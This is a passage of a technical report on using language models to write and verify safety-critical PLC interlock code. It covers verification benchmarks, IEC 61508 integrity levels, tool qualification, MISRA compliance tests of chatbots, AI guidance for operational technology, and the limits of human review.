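According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a model needs the code, the specification and the proof to produce a verified program. In Dafny and Verus, languages designed for verification, a solver does much of the proof with hints from the author, while Lean requires the author to write more of the steps.

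Writing the proof used to be the obvious obstacle. Wei and colleagues cite the CLEVER benchmark, on which models completed about 1 of 161 Lean tasks from start to finish. That figure is out of date, because models now write large machine-checked proofs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) used a loop that returns the verifier's errors to the model, which then revises the code and its proof hints. The loop verified 725 of the 782 programs in the DafnyBench benchmark (92.7%), 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result.

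DafnyBench supplies the specifications, so this result shows how well models can meet a given specification, not whether they can write the right one. Breen and colleagues also found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different aspects of a program. Verified code is therefore still worth testing.

*VeriContest* (2026), which uses programming-contest problems in Verus, reports that the reasoning needed for proofs remains a challenge even once models can write the language reliably. Models' error rates at each stage are hard to compare because, as *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out, existing benchmarks mostly test one stage at a time. The bottleneck has clearly shifted on tasks that come with a specification, but there is no good measurement for projects that start from a written request.

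For safety, it matters more that a failed proof produces an error, while a wrong specification can still lead to a successful proof. After an error, the loop can try again or hand the task to an engineer. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* notes that in most systems, the only check on the specification is a person reading it. An engineer can read the three valve rules in a minute, but needs to know the plant to notice that none of them covers a valve that sticks open after the program has told it to close.

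## What do safety standards and infrastructure authorities require?

Safety standards specify how a company must develop and check a program such as the pump interlock, whether a person or a language model drafts it. The requirements depend on whether the model is used during development or in the running plant. During development, the model helps engineers write the program, people verify the result, and the controller then runs fixed code without the model. In the running plant, the model might, for example, decide when to restart the pump.

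ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation, covers both cases. Its scope, as listed by the British standards body BSI, also includes AI combined with conventional protection. For example, a model might choose a pump's speed while an ordinary interlock can still stop the pump.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable systems that protect people. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it as a recommendation, but laws, contracts and certifiers can make it binding. The standard grades each safety function by a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4.

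Suppose the pump moves a toxic liquid, so an overheated seal could injure someone. The tank runs low about once a year, and the company will tolerate one such accident in 200 years. The interlock may then fail at most once in every 200 times it has to act, a probability of 0.005, which is in the range for SIL 2. The whole function has to meet this figure, including the level sensor and the switch that cuts power to the pump.

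Other industries use similar scales:

| Standard | Field | Levels, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| DO-178C | Software in aircraft | Level E to Level A |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D |
| EN 50716 | Railway software | Basic Integrity, then SIL 1 to SIL 4 |

Developers must provide more evidence at higher safety levels, and much of that evidence is the same in every field. *Traceability* means that each safety requirement is linked to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. *Independence* means that someone other than the author verifies the work, and at high levels that person may have to come from another department or company. Coding rules ban constructs that often cause errors. Developers must also justify their trust in the tools they use.

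A second call to the same model doesn't provide this independence, because the standards mean separate people or organisations. Models also often share errors. The requirement is becoming more explicit: IEC is adding levels of independence to the next edition of IEC 61508, and the 2026 edition of the machinery standard IEC 62061 includes independence requirements for software verification (IEC, 2026).

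Repeated drafting is not in itself an obstacle to meeting safety standards. The guidance in CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023), the European railway software standard, includes several examples of iterative development.

### Can a team prove an integrity level by testing?

In principle it can, but it needs a large number of tests. A *demand* is an occasion on which the safety function has to act, such as the tank running low. If the interlock fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes n independent demands is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, a team needs enough failure-free demands to bring that chance down to 5%:

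n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

| Claimed failure probability | Level this reaches | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The pump's target of 0.005 would take 598 demands. At one demand a year, the plant would need about 600 years to collect them.

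A simulator could run 598 demands overnight, but they count only if they vary as real demands do. The program gives the same outputs for the same inputs and stored state, so repeating one scenario 598 times amounts to a single test. The sample must also include stuck sensors and broken cables as often as they occur in the plant. The tests that the loop used to choose the program can't count, because the loop rejected drafts until one passed. Any later edit restarts the count, since the edited program may fail in new ways.

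For functions that act continuously, engineers count failures per hour instead. The certification company UL (2024) calculates that justifying SIL 1 from past use takes 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence and at least 4.6 million at 99%. A single controller would take about 342 years to run for 3 million hours. SIL 2 requires ten times as many hours as SIL 1.

Research benchmarks are much smaller. In Kim and colleagues' simulated plant, none of the 11 programs with fully verified properties broke a safety rule. Even if those 11 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to 24% of such programs breaking one. Benchmarks like this also measure the share of programs that are faulty, whereas an integrity level concerns how often one installed function fails when it is needed.

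### Why the standards rely on process

A relay can wear out at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate its failure rate from records of similar relays. A fault in a program, which engineers call a *systematic* fault, is there from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. In the draft third edition of IEC 61508's software part, IEC (2025) acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures can't in general be quantified. Developers can instead claim a level if they have followed the process and used the techniques the standard prescribes for that level.

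Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 properties that this process should give the software, including correctness, simplicity, predictability and freedom from interference. More than 200 requirements in the standard contribute to these properties. No single test shows that software has all 16, so an assessor looks for evidence from every stage of the work.

IEC bases its requirements on practical experience in industry, mostly with programs that people wrote or conventional tools generated. A process that catches human programmers' mistakes may be less effective against a language model's mistakes. For instance, model-written code can look tidy and still process a sensor reading incorrectly. Following the standard is necessary for a safety claim, but there is little evidence that it works equally well for model-written code.

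### What kind of tool is the model?

IEC 61508 divides development tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can directly or indirectly put an error into the running program. A T2 tool, such as test software, can miss a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can contribute to the running program. EN 50716 uses the same classes, and QA Systems' *From EN 50128 to EN 50716* quotes that standard's rule that developers must justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools at SIL 1 to 4.

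The parts of a self-checking loop would fall into these classes:

| Part of the loop | What its error could do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes or repairs PLC code | Put a fault into the program | T3 |
| Compiler | Put a fault into the program | T3 |
| Model that writes tests or reviews code | Miss a fault | T2 |
| Simulator or model checker | Miss a fault | T2 |

A reviewing model that can also edit the program belongs in T3. A code-writing model can be treated as a typing aid only to the extent that engineers actually read and test the source code it produces.

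*Tool qualification* is the process of showing that a tool's errors are unlikely to make the product unsafe. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* explains that this can be because the errors are few or because they can't affect safety. UL lists several kinds of evidence:

- **Validation:** testers compare the tool's behaviour with its documented requirements. No document defines which program a language model should produce for every prompt, so there is little to compare it with.
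- **History of use:** the tool has a long record of success. A language model's record may stop being relevant when its provider releases a new version.
- **Development under a safety standard:** the tool's makers followed the same kind of process as the makers of a safety system. A general-purpose model learns its behaviour from data, which makes this very hard to show.
- **Error detection:** other measures catch the tool's errors. This is the only practical option for a language model today.

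Standards in other fields support the same approach. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* notes that the companion standard DO-330 has five qualification levels. The strictest, TQL-1, applies to a tool whose unverified output becomes part of Level A software. Under ISO 26262, the need for qualification depends on whether a tool could cause or miss a safety fault and how likely later steps are to detect the error. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification.

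In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union's aviation safety agency applies this principle to AI (EASA, 2026). It proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

A loop that tests the program is only a drafting aid if engineers still verify the program in full. If they save time by dropping their own tests because the loop has already run some, the loop replaces part of the verification and needs qualification itself.

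The drafts of IEC 61508's third edition also distinguish two ways to verify a tool's output. In IEC (2025), *direct verification* doesn't depend on any other software tool, while *indirect verification* does. An engineer who works through the interlock on paper verifies it directly. Using a compiler, test suite or model checker is indirect, so the safety argument also has to cover errors in those tools, such as the skipped timer that led a verifier to report the stairwell light as safe.

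### What the loop's log can supply as evidence

A well-kept log could save engineers a lot of paperwork, but it can't supply everything that an assessor needs.

| Evidence | What the log can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Defined configuration | Versions of the model, prompt and tools, and a digital fingerprint of the final file | Confirmation that the plant runs that file |
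| Closure of issues | Each failed check, the edit that followed and the new result | A decision that the fix suits the plant |
| Traceability | Proposed links between requirements, code and tests | A check that each link is correct |
| Testing | Inputs, expected values and observed values | Expected values from a source other than the model |
| Independence | A record of what carried out each check | A separate reviewer |
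| Complete requirements | The requirements the loop received | A hazard analysis by people who know the plant |

The log should also keep rejected drafts and failed tests. It should not present the model's explanation of an edit as proof of why the edit works, since such explanations can be wrong, as GridDebugAgent's probably was.

Repeatability is another of the 16 properties, and language models are poor at it. In their survey of the ESBMC verifier, Dantas and colleagues note that the same prompt at the same temperature setting can produce a correct repair on one run and a subtly wrong one on the next. They call this a structural obstacle wherever regulation requires reproducibility.

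Non-determinism is less of an obstacle when the model is only a drafting aid. Two human programmers wouldn't write identical code either. The assessor needs to rebuild the final program and repeat its tests, which is possible if the team has frozen the source code and the tools. But non-determinism is a serious problem if the team wants to qualify the model itself or regenerate the code for each release.

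Verification also limits how much money a model can save. Dantas and colleagues cite an industry estimate of about $100 per line for software at DO-178C's Level A. At that rate, a 500-line program costs about $50,000, so a first draft that costs a few cents saves little unless it also makes the verification evidence easier to produce.

### Model-written code and the MISRA rules

Coding rules are easier to check because a program can test code against many of them. The MISRA rules restrict how programmers use C and C++ in critical systems. For example, they forbid some automatic conversions between number types, which can change a value without warning.

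In June 2025, Umer asked five free chatbots to write C++ code that calculates checksums, the short codes that reveal errors in transmitted data (*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, 2025). The prompt required full compliance with MISRA. Umer then checked the code against the MISRA C++:2008 rules with the static analyser PC-lint Plus.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it compile? |
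|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations didn't compile. The totals are a crude measure of quality, though, because twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data and only one was in the checksum functions. When Umer gave ChatGPT that line and the rule it broke, the model fixed it.

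The test used one program from each chatbot, and the models are now old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. It does show that asking for compliance in the prompt is not enough, and that an analyser's report can give the model specific problems to repair. A clean report would still leave the program's behaviour untested, so an interlock that ignores the low-level reading could follow every MISRA rule.

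### Models in the running plant

When a model acts in a running plant, nobody can verify all its outputs beforehand. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published guidance on this for *operational technology* (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that a model can invent plausible but false information.

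The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't rule out models elsewhere in a plant. The agencies say companies typically use LLMs in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models in the layers closer to the machines. They advise sending data out of the control network to the AI system instead of giving that system permanent access to the network.

Their sections on testing, oversight and failure describe a sequence that would also suit model-written control code:

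1. Test on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick changes.
2. Move to more realistic systems outside production, including real controller hardware.
3. Use the live system only after enough testing elsewhere.
4. Set thresholds for safe behaviour, and return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI system's outputs fall below them.
5. Add the ways in which the AI system can fail, and the steps for bypassing it, to the plant's safety and incident procedures.

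The agencies allow the use of virtual controllers to speed up testing when the physical effects don't need modelling. Interlocks usually do need that modelling, as Kim and colleagues found when programs that had passed runtime checks failed in a simulated plant.

If AI changes control logic while the plant is running, the agencies recommend safety limits, readings from other sensors, and points where a person must intervene. They advise particular caution here because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

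The warning about safety decisions still matters to engineers who use a model only to write code, not to run the plant. If the request for an interlock doesn't give a trip level and the model chooses 10%, the model has made a safety decision. A loop should stop and ask for any missing safety limit.

### Regulators and new standards

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover data-driven machine learning. The agency will extend the framework to generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA published a broader concept paper for consultation in June 2026. An industry standard for AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). Aviation has a clear principle for tools,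 but its detailed rules for language models are unfinished.

EN 50716, the newer general software standard for railways, combines the rules for signalling and trains. Slovakia's edition of this CENELEC standard set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing its predecessor, EN 50128. Railways have no separate route for language models within the tool classes described above.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC (2026) closed voting on the software part on 13 November 2026. The new edition adds requirements for repeating tests after changes. It also adds an annex on development tools, which in the 2025 draft covers a tool's configuration, its history of use, and the evidence needed to trust it. These rules suit a loop that edits code repeatedly, but they were not written specifically for language models.

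IEC refers developers to separate guidance for AI inside a safety function. The scope of BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers "class I" algorithms, which existing safety methods can deal with. It covers "class II" algorithms, which need extra methods, only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. A language model that makes decisions in the plant would at best be class II. According to ELISA's slides, the 22440 draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could help with models used during development. The part of 22440 with worked examples was still at the committee stage in April 2026.

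The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must manage risks, control the quality of data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure suitable accuracy and robustness. The company that uses the system must monitor it, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

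The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A model-written interlock that runs as fixed logic would probably not count as an AI system under the Act, but it would still need to meet the ordinary safety rules for its industry.

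### How well does human review work as the last check?

Standards and authorities leave final responsibility with people, but neither the OT guidance nor EASA's paper gives figures for how often reviewers catch errors. The verification studies provide mixed evidence on how well reviewers do. PLC engineers corrected nearly half of the formal tasks in the SemaPLC study, so experts can find faults that earlier checks missed. But Dantas and colleagues report that ESBMC found previously unknown defects in the specification for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which dozens of security engineers had reviewed.

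A review's value depends on which errors remain. In this report's first example, 560 of 1,000 drafts passed the tests, and 20 of those were wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct draft.

| Wrong drafts the reviewer catches | Wrong drafts left | Share of approved drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 16 | 2.9% |
| 60% | 8 | 1.5% |

The lower catch rate may be more realistic, because wrong drafts that pass one check tend to pass the next. Only one draft in 28 is wrong, so the reviewer also sees long runs of correct programs and can easily stop looking closely.

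A team can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by adding known faults to some programs and removing them before release. The planted faults should resemble the model's mistakes, and the sample needs to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

The reviewer also needs the sensor's data sheet and the hazard analysis. It helps to work out from these what the pump should do before reading the model's tests or explanation, since these may repeat the model's misreading.

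Engineers have time to review a program before it is installed, but an operator overseeing a model in a running plant may have only seconds. False alarms make the operator's job harder. Suppose a model detects 95% of dangerous conditions and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. If a dangerous condition occurs in one hour out of 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one. The OT guidance therefore advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. It also warns that relying on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when the system fails.

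EASA likewise considers it insufficient to simply place a person "in the loop". It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. An operator can reasonably decide whether to accept a model's advice to restart the pump after maintenance. But when the tank is running dry, the interlock has to stop the pump without waiting for the operator or the model.
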